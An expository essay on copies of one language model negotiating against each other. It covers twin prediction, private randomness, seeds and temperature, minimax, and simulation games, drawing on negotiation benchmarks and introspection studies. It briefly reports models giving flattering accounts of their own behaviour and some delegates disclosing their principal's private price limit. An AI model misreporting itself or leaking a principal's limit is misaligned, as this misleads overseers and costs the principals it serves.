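# Private randomness as protection when copies of one AI model bargain against each other

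## Two copies in one negotiation: what can be predicted and what can be hidden

In automated negotiation, people and firms have AI agents bargain for them. Someone selling a bicycle, for example, describes it to an agent and says what price to aim for and what price to refuse. The agent then finds buyers, haggles and closes a deal. The person or firm is the *principal*, and the agent is the *delegate*. Many delegates run on large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time, and many people use the same few models. A buyer's delegate and a seller's delegate can therefore easily be copies of the same model.

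Two such delegates are *copies*. They have different private instructions but the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to any text), so they share general habits, such as how high to open, how fast to concede and when to give up. A copy can therefore forecast its counterpart by *twin prediction*, which means working out what it would do in the other's place, or running itself in that position and observing the result. Choosing at random is an old defence in game theory against an opponent who forecasts well. *Private randomness* means random draws that the counterpart can neither see nor reproduce. How much it protects a copy depends on what the counterpart is trying to find out.

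Markets where copies of one model trade with each other already exist on a small scale. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and had its model Claude interview each of them about what they wanted to buy or sell, and at what prices. Each person's answers were used to write separate instructions for their own AI delegate, and the delegates then traded real belongings over the office chat system without human intervention. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, so every deal was between copies. Goods changed hands in only one of the four runs, which was one of these two, and its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

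In one exchange from an all-Opus run, a buyer's delegate advertised that it had up to $100 for the right bicycle. The seller's delegate, another copy, offered a folding bike at around $75, the buyer's delegate suggested $55, and they closed at $65 after the seller's delegate proposed splitting the difference. That price is halfway between the two offers, but the real gains were split quite unevenly if the seller would have taken $40, or if the buyer would have gone to $90.

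Private instructions may matter less than the shared model. In Project Deal, telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what it earned or paid, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees' delegates traded books, re-ran its trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Neither result measures whether copies can predict each other. But if bargaining behavior depends mostly on habits in the weights, a copy starts out with most of what it needs to predict its counterpart.

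### What a delegate has to hide

A principal's *reservation value* is the most it will pay as a buyer or the least it will accept as a seller. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses these values to score language models that haggle over a single item, where neither side can see the other's value. If the buyer's reservation value is b and the seller's is s, the *surplus*, or total gain from trade, is b − s. A price p gives the buyer the share (b − p)/(b − s) of the surplus and the seller the share (p − s)/(b − s). If b is below s, a trade would create no gain, so the right outcome is no deal.

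Economists call the private information that shapes a player's behaviour the player's *type*, and it can include more than a price limit. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a general type with four parts: the reservation value, the payoff from walking away, the urgency of the deal, and a behavioural part such as a conciliatory or aggressive stance. The reservation value translates most directly into money and is usually the part a principal most wants to keep from the other side.

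### The draw, the strategy and the type

A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each possible move. For example, a buyer's delegate faced with a price of 70 might accept with probability 0.6 and refuse with probability 0.4. The *draw* is the random outcome that determines whether it accepts or refuses.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways one player can pay to simulate the other player's robot before a game. In pure-strategy simulation, the simulating player learns the exact move the robot will make. In mixed-strategy simulation, the player learns only the probability of each move. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, a player who knows its move in advance wins every time, but a player who knows only the probabilities gains no advantage.

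A player may also want to learn the other's type, which neither kind of simulation targets directly. Kovařík and colleagues note in their survey of related work that a different line of research covers players who pay to learn what others know rather than what they do.

A delegate's behaviour is a rule that assigns probabilities to its next move, given its type and the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues write their simulated bargaining partner in this form. Their test hides both the rule and the type from the agent under test, while the evaluator sees both. A copy bargaining against another copy knows more than that agent but less than the evaluator. It has something close to the other copy's rule, because it runs on the same one, but it doesn't know the other copy's type.

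A copy can use the model's rule for turning instructions into moves to predict its counterpart's likely moves from a guess at the counterpart's instructions. It can also use the rule to infer from a move which instructions would have produced it. If the model opens with a bid of 30 when its limit is 60, and with a bid of 45 when its limit is 100, a copy that sees an opening bid of 45 can infer that its counterpart's limit is 100.

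Randomness helps against these in very different degrees, and a password shows why. Kovařík and colleagues describe a player who has to lock his profits behind a password. If the other player can foresee his draws, she foresees the password and takes the money. If she can learn only his strategy, a randomly generated password keeps it safe. This works because one password is as good as another, so chance can pick it. A reservation value is different: it is a fact about the principal, the delegate cannot draw a new one, and a delegate that serves its principal at all has to behave differently when the limit is 60 than when it is 100. (It could behave the same way whatever the limit, which economists call *pooling*, but then it sometimes has to pass up a better move.)

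### Temperature and seed

A language model already contains a randomiser of a sort. At each step it gives every candidate for the next piece of text, or *token*, a numerical score, and converts the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the standard formula, called softmax. If option i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

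where T is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. A low temperature piles the probability onto the highest score, and a high one spreads it out. For a bargaining example, pretend that a whole reply is a single token and that a delegate has three of them to choose from:

| Reply | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
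| Make a counter-offer | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| Walk away | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

The program chooses by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.665 means accept, one from 0.665 to 0.910 means make a counter-offer, and anything higher means walk away. A draw of 0.80 therefore produces a counter-offer. At T = 0.5, the same draw produces an acceptance, because the interval for accepting extends to 0.867.

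The random number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes a long stream of numbers from one starting number, the *seed*. The same seed always gives the same stream. Hydari and Iqbal spell out what follows for two replicas of a model that have the same weights, the same text in front of them, the same settings and generators in the same state. Both compute the same probabilities and take the same number from the stream, so both write the same first token. Now they again have the same text in front of them, and their generators have moved on by the same step, so the second token matches too, and so on to the end. (This assumes that the hardware does identical arithmetic for both. On a commercial service the scores can shift slightly with whatever other requests the server is handling, and no seed controls that.)

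A high temperature alone does not make a delegate's choices secret. A counterpart with the seed, the settings and the full instructions could reproduce every "random" choice. Without the seed, it could still compute the probabilities, but if it also lacked the instructions, it would have to guess them. The table also makes real delegates look better at randomizing than they are. Actual models score word fragments, so the temperature changes the odds of a *price* only indirectly, and language models that try to follow stated odds often miss them.

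### The 100/60 sale

A small example lets us put prices on this. A seller owns an item that costs her nothing to give up. A buyer values it at either 100 or 60, with equal probability. The buyer's delegate knows which, but the seller's delegate knows only the odds. After any conversation between the delegates, the seller's delegate names one final price, and the buyer's delegate accepts if the price is no higher than the buyer's value.

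Only prices of 60 and 100 make sense. Below 60, the seller charges less than either type of buyer would pay, and between 60 and 100 she loses the low-value buyer while still charging the high-value one less than he would pay. The seller's delegate should ask 60, because that price always sells, while a price of 100 sells half the time and earns 50 on average.

Now suppose the seller's delegate has picked up a clue and believes that the buyer's value is 100 with probability q. A price of 60 still earns 60, while a price of 100 earns 100q on average, so the delegate switches to 100 once q is above 0.6. Without a clue, q is 0.5, so even a noisy clue may be enough to make it switch.

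The high-value buyer gains 40 while the seller's delegate stays below the threshold, paying 60 for something worth 100. Once the seller's delegate discovers the type, that buyer pays 100 and gains nothing. The low-value buyer gains nothing either way. If the seller's delegate always discovers the type, the seller's average earnings rise from 60 to 80 and the buyer's average gain falls from 20 to 0. The total is 80 in both cases, so perfect discovery here only moves money from one principal to the other.

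Personalised pricing also shifts surplus from buyers to sellers in real markets, though the effects are more mixed than in the 100/60 sale. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut total consumer surplus by 23%. More than 60% of the consumers got a lower price, which cannot happen in the 100/60 sale because the uninformed seller already charges the low price.

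In this sale, the buyer's delegate makes a last decision that follows from its type, and randomizing that decision would only make it refuse good prices or accept bad ones. Any protection must therefore come from what its earlier behaviour lets the seller's delegate infer, or from a different rule about which prices to accept.

### When prediction does no harm

The high-value buyer in the sale loses everything to discovery because the seller's delegate learns that the buyer's delegate will agree to any price up to 100. If the buyer's delegate instead insisted on an even split, it would accept 50 or less and refuse anything higher, since the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is 100. A seller's delegate that predicts this perfectly can do no better than ask for 50. The buyer then keeps 50, which is more than the 40 that secrecy was worth with the more pliable delegate. This buyer wants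 the forecast to be accurate, because a seller's delegate that didn't foresee the refusal might ask for 60, and the deal would collapse.

The even-splitter can safely reveal its strategy, but it still benefits from hiding its type, which here is the buyer's value. If the seller's delegate knows the even-split rule but not the value, it can ask 30, which both types of buyer accept, or 50, which only the high-value buyer accepts. Asking 30 earns 30 and asking 50 earns 25 on average, so the delegate asks 30, and the high-value buyer keeps a surplus of 70.

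Insisting on half is also difficult in practice because the delegates have to know what half is. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which has pairs of language models bargain with private limits, puts the even split at the midpoint of the two true reservation prices, and neither delegate knows both. Xie shows that two delegates can apply the same fairness rule to different estimates and fail to trade. In the sale, a seller's delegate that wrongly takes the buyer's value to be 100 might hold out for 50, while a buyer's delegate with a true value of 60 holds out for 30. Each demands exactly half of what it believes the trade is worth, and they miss a trade worth 60.

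Predictability can even make a deal possible. In the trust game of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot, which will either split a $40,000 profit with her or steal the loan. If she can't predict the robot, she refuses, and both get nothing. If she can pay $2,000 to learn its actual move, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) in which both do better than that. But if the robot has private randomness, Alice can learn only its probabilities, and Bob has an incentive to make it steal some of the time. He can lower its probability of splitting the profit to 100/120, about 83%, before Alice would expect to lose money on the loan. At that probability she only breaks even on average and can't recover the $2,000, so she stops checking, and Bob then does best with a robot that always steals. Alice anticipates this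 and refuses to lend, so Bob loses his $20,000 share of the profit because his robot could keep its draw secret.

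## How well a copy can predict its counterpart, and whether it profits

Suppose the seller's delegate in the bicycle negotiation is about to ask $70 and is trying to predict whether the buyer's delegate, a copy of the same model, will agree. It can use twin prediction, through introspection or simulation, and it can also study how the buyer's delegate behaved in earlier deals.

### Introspection, simulation and statistics

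Introspection takes the least computation of the prediction methods, because it needs only one question. The seller's delegate guesses the buyer's instructions, asks itself what it would do as a buyer with a $100 limit if a seller wanted $70, and uses the answer as its forecast. But the answer only describes the model's behaviour, and the procedure doesn't check whether the model actually behaves that way.

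Simulation replaces the description with the behaviour. The delegate, or the software around it, writes a guessed version of the buyer's instructions, gives them to the model together with the conversation so far and the $70 offer, and records the reply. Replies vary from run to run, so it repeats this a few hundred times and counts the acceptances. Then it changes the guessed limit and starts again. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

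| Guessed limit | Runs | Acceptances | Estimated probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 2.8 points |
| $85 | 200 | 90 | 45% | 3.5 points |
| $100 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 2.8 points |

The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of acceptances and n is the number of runs. Each row gives the buyer's strategy at this point in the talks for one guessed type. The seller's delegate has to infer which row applies from what the buyer's delegate has already done, because the runs don't show it. No number of runs reveals the draw either.

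Statistical prediction requires only records of earlier games, not a copy of the agent. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this approach on 91 agents that students had built for a university hackathon. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or the smaller Flash-Lite, but each had its own prompts, control code and fallback rules. A predictor saw between 0 and 16 of an agent's earlier games, then forecast whether that agent would accept an offer and what it would offer next. The predictor could not see the players' private values. The score for acceptance forecasts, AUC, is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen refused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

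One of the predictors was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which made it close to a copy of its targets. When the agents haggled over a price, it scored 0.486 with no earlier games to look at, which is no better than guessing. It scored 0.684 with two games and 0.785 with sixteen. A statistical model trained on the decisions of 13 other language models did better, scoring 0.808 with no earlier games of the target and 0.852 with sixteen. It used a small Qwen3 model only to turn the dialogue into numbers. Gemini was even weaker at forecasting amounts. In games where two agents split a sum of money, its forecasts of the next offer were worse, even after sixteen games, than predicting the average offer every time.

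This is an imperfect test of twin prediction, because Gemini had to forecast someone else's agent, did not run itself on guessed instructions, and knew nothing of the code that the students had wrapped around the model. But a delegate that only tries to imagine itself in its counterpart's position is doing something similar, and here an outsider with good records predicted better than Gemini did.

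### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Introspection would help a copy predict its counterpart if models had information about themselves that outside observers lacked. Binder, Chua and colleagues argued in *Looking Inward* (2025) that they do. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to predict properties of their own responses, and these models predicted better than other models trained on records of the same behaviour. They took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that the records don't contain.

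An alternative explanation is that a model's answers fit its own behaviour best only because no other model in the comparison is similar enough to it. Language models learn from much the same text by much the same methods, and they share many habits. If similarity explains the advantage, a similar enough model should predict the first one about as well, without any inside knowledge.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) set up a test that can separate the two explanations. They measured twelve models and model variants from six labs on nine behavioural evaluations. In one of these, a model answers exam questions correctly and the user then challenges its answers. The measured rate is how often the model abandons them in each subject. They then asked for predictions of these rates and correlated the predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 means that predictions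 and measured rates rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on itself, with its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | +0.28 |
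| Other models on themselves, averaged, with the exact questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

More information helps, but asking a model about itself helps no more than asking it about AI agents in general. The last two rows put the model at a slight disadvantage, since averaging over several models cancels out their individual errors. A fairer comparison tests whether each model's answers fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models, a difference of 0.02.

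The self-descriptions were also flattering. Llama-3.3-70B, asked how often it would give in to pushback, answered 0% for every subject. Across the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates of their own rate were 0.15 lower than their estimates for a generic AI agent. None of the nine evaluations involved haggling, but a copy that tries to predict its counterpart by asking itself how soon it would give in on price may well get a similarly flattering answer. It would probably predict better by asking how a typical AI agent would behave.

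Blandfort and Pawar also tried training in the style of Binder and colleagues, on four models. The models learned to predict the behaviour in their training records, but the training changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training. This might not be a handicap for predicting a twin, because the counterpart is still running the earlier version. A greater obstacle is that the skill did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour, so a delegate would presumably need training on bargaining specifically.

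### An exact copy and a close relative

If a model's self-knowledge is mostly knowledge of AI assistants in general, a principal gains little by ensuring that the other side's delegate runs on a different model, because a very similar model can predict its counterpart by introspection about as well as an exact copy can.

How much a different model would lose depends on how much models differ in the relevant behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliably measurable variation specific to the individual model ranges from about 4% for the subjects a model finds hard to about 97% for whether a tool-using agent breaks the policies it works under. Bargaining may be closer to the high end. Each of the thirteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested had a stable style. For example, GLM-5.1 anchored its price and held on to it, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly. Styles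 varied much more between models than a single model's style varied between kinds of counterpart.

Simulation has an advantage in predicting a style of that sort, because running the weights reproduces the style whether or not the model could describe it. But the simulating delegate doesn't have to be a copy. If the buyer's delegate runs on a commercial model, a seller whose own delegate runs on a different model can rent the buyer's model and feed it guesses at the buyer's instructions. To do this, the seller needs to know which model to rent. Two copies don't have to find that out, at least if they know that they are copies.

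The prediction depends heavily on the guess at the instructions. In one of their methods, Blandfort and Pawar wrote new scenarios resembling those in an evaluation, ran the model on them, and used the results as predictions. The average correlation was only +0.14, and it was no better (+0.11) when the scenario generator had the exact test questions. A bargaining delegate has the advantage of seeing the real conversation word for word, but it still has to guess the other delegate's private instructions and the code surrounding it.

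### From a good forecast to a better price

A delegate gains from predicting its counterpart only if the prediction changes how it bargains. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3-235B, as both buyer and seller in a car sale with ten terms, including price, warranty and delivery date. In some runs, one side's instructions included a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice on how to use them as leverage. This gave the delegate much of the information it would otherwise have to work out by predicting its copy.

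The delegates absorbed the information but didn't profit much from it. Halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers named the seller's main priorities, and which way the seller wanted to move on each, with over 70% accuracy. Results were scored on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is a side's ideal contract. Informing only the seller lowered the seller's average result from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. With 100 runs per condition, the seller's loss is less than two standard errors and might be chance, but there is no sign of the expected gain. Informing only the buyer raised the buyer's result by 0.016, well within the noise. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again helped the buyer (by 0.070) and not the seller.

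The turn-by-turn record suggests why. A seller's delegate that knew what the buyer wanted tended to offer it without asking for anything in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got essentially the same price as sellers who hadn't. The final price was far more closely related to the first price named than to how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made both delegates write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would demand for it. When both sides were informed, this raised the share of failed deals from 13% to 20%, and the agreements were no more efficient.

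Knowing someone's priorities is less useful than knowing their price limit, so one might expect delegates to do better with the limit itself. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, remarks that current language models frequently fail to exploit a reservation value they know. The source for this is *Used Car Salesbots?*, by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, in which five models each bargained against themselves over groceries worth a few dollars. In some runs one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range in which its counterpart's lay. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side takes most of the surplus. It got less than half in every case:

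| Model on both sides | Informed seller's share of surplus | Informed buyer's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% |

When neither side knew the other's limit, the Sonnet seller got 47.3%, so learning the buyer's limit reduced its result by almost 19 points. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen attribute this to the uninformed side opening ambitiously and the informed side conceding towards that opening. Their bargaining rules may have contributed, because both sides submitted offers simultaneously and the price was the midpoint once the offers crossed, so the informed side could not name a final price. However, they report that preliminary runs with alternating offers gave similar results. Liu's "frequently" if anything understates the result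 in these experiments, but five models bargaining over salt and bananas are a narrow basis for a general claim.

Liu also shows how much a delegate can lose when its counterpart does exploit the limit. *Faithful Delegates?* introduces a benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which a scripted counterpart offers exactly the disclosed limit and never moves from it. A careful rule-based agent earned 0.70 of the attainable surplus against this counterpart. The same agent with one added sentence stating its limit earned 0.00. The zero follows from the script, so it is a worst case and not an estimate of what today's delegates lose. Some delegates, however, reveal their principal's limit themselves, so a counterpart does not need to predict it. The 17 open-weight models that Liu tested did this in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

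Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, TERMS-Bench, measures a model's earnings and the accuracy of its stated beliefs about the simulated counterpart's type. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs, with an average error of 0.212, but came ninth in earnings, with 60.1% of the surplus. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate beliefs, with an error of 0.271, and earned 63.9%. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the counterpart's messages contained real hints of its stance. All thirteen models earned less with the hints, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of surplus. Apparently, friendly messages led them to concede too much and pressure disrupted their bargaining.

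One of their experiments points the other way. Zhang and colleagues computed the best possible policy against their simulator and asked how much of the gap between a model's earnings and that optimum would close if the model knew more. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of each counterpart type closed 1% of the gap. Giving it the type itself closed all of it. For Grok 4.20, the probabilities closed 18% and the type closed essentially all the rest. (GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, recovered almost nothing either way.)

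Opus 4.7 profits from knowing its counterpart's type in TERMS-Bench, but in *Used Car Salesbots?* it does worse when it knows its counterpart's limit. This is most likely because the counterparts behave differently. The TERMS-Bench simulator moves towards its own limit by formula, so a delegate that knows the limit can wait for it, whereas a live copy opens with an ambitious number and argues for it. More reasoning may also have helped, since Zhang and colleagues ran each model at its highest available reasoning setting, while the Claude models in *Used Car Salesbots?* had extended thinking switched off. However, the two GPT models in *Used Car Salesbots?* did reason, and they also failed to profit from knowing the limit.

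For copies, the difference between knowing how likely each counterpart type is and knowing the type for certain matters more than the average result. Simulation gives a delegate a strategy for each type it guesses, but from these it can usually infer only how likely each type is. In TERMS-Bench, even exactly correct probabilities helped the strong models little. If that carries over to live counterparts, a principal facing one of today's models may not need to hide its type completely, and could get most of the benefit by keeping the other side unsure.

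### What would change with stronger models

None of these bargaining experiments isolates the effect of being a copy. Cosentino and colleagues and *Used Car Salesbots?* use only same-model pairs, while TERMS-Bench and SovereignNegotiation-Bench use scripted counterparts. A proper test would keep the buyer's model fixed and alternate the seller between a copy and an equally capable different model, with the same information in both cases.

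The failure to exploit a known limit looks the least durable of the findings above. Greater general capability has not obviously fixed it, since the informed sides did no better with Opus 4.7 than with the far smaller Qwen3.5-9B, but training aimed at profit has. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, and its earnings rose by 34 to 37 percentage points of the surplus, depending on the training method. In one of the runs where they trained the seller instead, the average price ended above what the item was worth to the buyer.

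Weak self-knowledge may last longer. Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable gain at the frontier, although their estimate of the difference (+0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17) is consistent with a modest one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and the other models that succeeded did so less often. Detecting a planted concept is a different skill from predicting one's own behavior across many situations, and a delegate that can run simulations has less need of either skill.

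The trained Qwen3-8B buyer shows how much a buyer can gain from simulation without any self-knowledge. It learned by bargaining repeatedly against the original, untrained Qwen3-8B, which was identical to it when training began. That seller ran at a temperature of 0.1 during training, so it was nearly deterministic. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain a buyer could have learned to extract from a seller that chose at random.

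## What a secret draw protects when the strategy is known

The trained Qwen3-8B buyer learned to exploit a seller that hardly randomised. If a delegate does randomise, using a source nobody else can read, its counterpart still knows the exact odds because it is a copy, but in some situations knowing them does not help it.

### Auditing one of two shipments

A supplier sends a buyer two shipments, and the buyer's delegate has time to audit only one. The supplier's delegate can cheat by padding one shipment with inferior goods. The supplier then gains 10 if the buyer's delegate audits the other shipment, and loses 30 in penalties if the buyer's delegate audits the padded one. Honest delivery is worth 0.

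If the buyer's delegate always audits the larger shipment, or whichever one the shared model finds more suspicious, a copy on the supplier's side can work out which it will be, pad the other one and collect 10. If the buyer's delegate instead makes a secret even draw, cheating is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (−30) = −10

to the supplier. The supplier's delegate may know the model, the instructions and the odds, and it still does best to deliver honestly.

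The draw doesn't have to be perfectly even. If the first shipment's chance of an audit is p, cheating on it is worth 10 − 40p, and cheating on the second is worth 40p − 30. Both are negative as long as p is between 0.25 and 0.75. If a delegate aims for 50:50 but drifts to 70:30, cheating on the shipment less likely to be audited is still worth −2. At 80:20, it is worth 2.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, define the value of foreseeing a draw as how much more a player earns on average by replying to each actual move than by making its single best reply to the odds. With an even audit, a supplier that foresees each draw always pads the shipment that escapes inspection and earns 10, while a supplier that knows only the odds stays honest and earns 0. A supplier would therefore pay up to 10 for the buyer's seed and nothing for the odds.

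### The minimax guarantee and its floor

The audit is an instance of a general result, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It concerns *zero-sum* games, where one player wins exactly what the other loses. Write a_ij for what the first player wins when it plays move i and its opponent plays move j. If x and y are their mixed strategies, then

max_x min_y Σ x_i a_ij y_j = min_y max_x Σ x_i a_ij y_j

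On the left, the first player commits to its odds and the opponent replies knowing them. On the right, the order is reversed. The two sides are equal, so a player with optimal odds loses nothing when its opponent learns them, as long as the draw stays secret.

The equality can fail if each player has to choose a single move instead of setting odds over their moves. In a zero-sum version of the audit, where the buyer loses whatever the supplier gains, the buyer's best predictable audit guarantees it only −10, while the even draw guarantees it 0.

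All of this protection is lost if the opponent can foresee the draw. In the 2023 paper's example of a guessing game, two players each pick a number, and the guesser wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. With ten numbers, all equally likely to be drawn, the guesser averages −0.8 even if it knows the odds, but it wins every round if it knows the seed. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that when one player of a zero-sum game can give up some payoff to foresee the other's move, no equilibrium leaves the other player better off than in the original game, however much payoff the first player must give up.

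Minimax guarantees very little in bargaining. In the 100/60 sale, the buyer's delegate can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 by refusing every price above its principal's value, and a seller's delegate that cared only about hurting the buyer could hold it to 0 by asking for 1,000. Randomising doesn't raise that guarantee. The high-value buyer keeps 40 when its type is secret because the seller wants to make a sale, a motive that is absent in a game of pure conflict.

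Thomas Schelling made the same distinction in *Randomization of threats and promises* (1959). In a zero-sum game, randomising keeps an adversary from anticipating one's play. Where conflict mixes with common interest, he argued, a player often wants the other side to anticipate its play correctly. A zero-sum contest can also be part of a larger game that is not zero-sum. In a limited war, a country may want its enemy to know which limits it will observe, and still send out its aircraft at random within them. Similarly, both firms in a supply contract gain from knowing the terms, but the buyer has good reason to hide the audit schedule.

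### Where the draw happens

A model of such mixed games needs to specify exactly what the predicting player learns. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík and colleagues do this by putting the difference between pure-strategy and mixed-strategy simulation into formulas. Alice pays a cost c to simulate Bob's robot, then plays her best reply to what she has learned. If the robot's mixed strategy is σ and u(a, s) is Alice's payoff from playing a against the move s, her expected payoffs are:

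- pure-strategy simulation, which reveals the draw: E_{s∼σ}[max_a u(a, s)] − c
- mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only σ: max_a E_{s∼σ}[u(a, s)] − c

Learning the robot's odds differs from foreseeing its draw only in that Alice must choose her reply before she knows the draw. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the robot picks each move with equal probability. If getting either kind of information takes c off Alice's score, she expects 1 − c from foreseeing the draw, since she always wins, and −c from learning the odds, since every reply averages 0.

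Who does the randomising also matters. Suppose Bob rolls a die at home and then sends a robot that can only play rock. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals rock, because the robot itself has no randomness. Similarly, if a principal flips a coin and writes "hold out for the full price" into its delegate's instructions, the result of the flip stays secret only as long as the instructions do. A delegate that calls a randomiser tool when it decides keeps its draw secret even from a counterpart that has read the instructions.

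### How a secret draw destroys trust

In the trust game, Bob's robot cooperates if it splits its profit with Alice and defects if it keeps her loan. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out. Suppose she can pay 2 to simulate the robot and foresee its actual move. If the robot defects with probability d, she earns 20 − 120d on average by trusting blindly and 18 − 20d by simulating first, because she then trusts only when the robot is about to cooperate. The two payoffs are equal at d = 0.02. Bob earns 20 when the robot cooperates. When it defects, he earns 100 if Alice hasn't simulated and 0 if she has, so he is indifferent when she simulates 80% of the time. These probabilities form a rather good equilibrium,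 in which the robot defects one time in fifty, Alice earns 17.6 on average, and Bob earns 20.

Cheaper simulation would improve the outcome further because the robot would steal less often. Its defection rate is c/100, so if a simulation cost $200 instead of $2,000, it would steal one time in five hundred. Alice would look just as often as before, because her 80% depends only on Bob's payoffs. The 2023 paper finds this pattern in simulation games generally. Between certain threshold prices, the simulating player's strategy stays fixed, and the simulated player's strategy changes in proportion to the cost.

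Private randomness undoes this. If the robot cooperates with probability k and keeps its draw secret, Alice's expected gain from trusting it is 120k − 100, and Bob's is 100 − 80k.

| Robot's chance of cooperating | Alice's gain if she trusts | Bob's gain if she trusts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2.0 | 32.0 |
| 83.3% | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| 80% | −4.0 | 36.0 |

A robot that cooperates 99% of the time passes Alice's inspection as surely as one that always cooperates, and it earns Bob more. At 85%, Alice just recovers the 2 she paid for the simulation. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob can lower the rate to 83.3%.

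Bob should never send a robot more cooperative than the 83.3% robot, because the 83.3% robot does better whenever Alice trusts. He also doesn't want to send one slightly below 83.3%, because Alice would reject it if she looked, and a robot that always defects would earn more if she didn't. So any robot that Alice might inspect gives her at most 0, which can't make up for the 2 she loses by inspecting, and trust collapses. Bob would be better off handing over his seed.

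The collapse depends on the assumption that Alice always plays her best reply to what she learns, so she accepts any robot that leaves her no worse off than walking out. If she is instead known to reject every robot below 95%, Bob's best acceptable robot is the 95% one, which earns her 14 and him 24. By the same reasoning as before, there is then an equilibrium in which Bob sends this robot 98% of the time and a thief 2% of the time, and Alice inspects 76% of the time, earning about 11.7 to Bob's 24. This restores trust while the draws stay secret. Like the even-splitter's trick in the 100/60 sale, it works only if Bob knows that she will refuse. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that excluding such threats limits how widely their results apply.

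### Trusting by halves

Even without such a threat, Alice can do better if she has an option between trusting fully and walking out. Kovařík and colleagues add partial trust, in which she registers the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. Each party's profit falls to 10, but a defecting robot can take only 25 from her.

Full trust still earns Alice 120k − 100, and partial trust earns her 10k − 25(1 − k), or 35k − 25. She is indifferent when

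120k − 100 = 35k − 25, so k = 75/85 ≈ 88.2%

Below 88.2%, Alice would switch to partial trust and Bob's earnings would drop from 29.4 to about 11.8, so he goes no lower. (Kovařík and colleagues print 88.3%, next to a fraction that contains an error.) With an inspected robot, Alice is now left with 5.9 instead of nothing, which can pay for the inspection.

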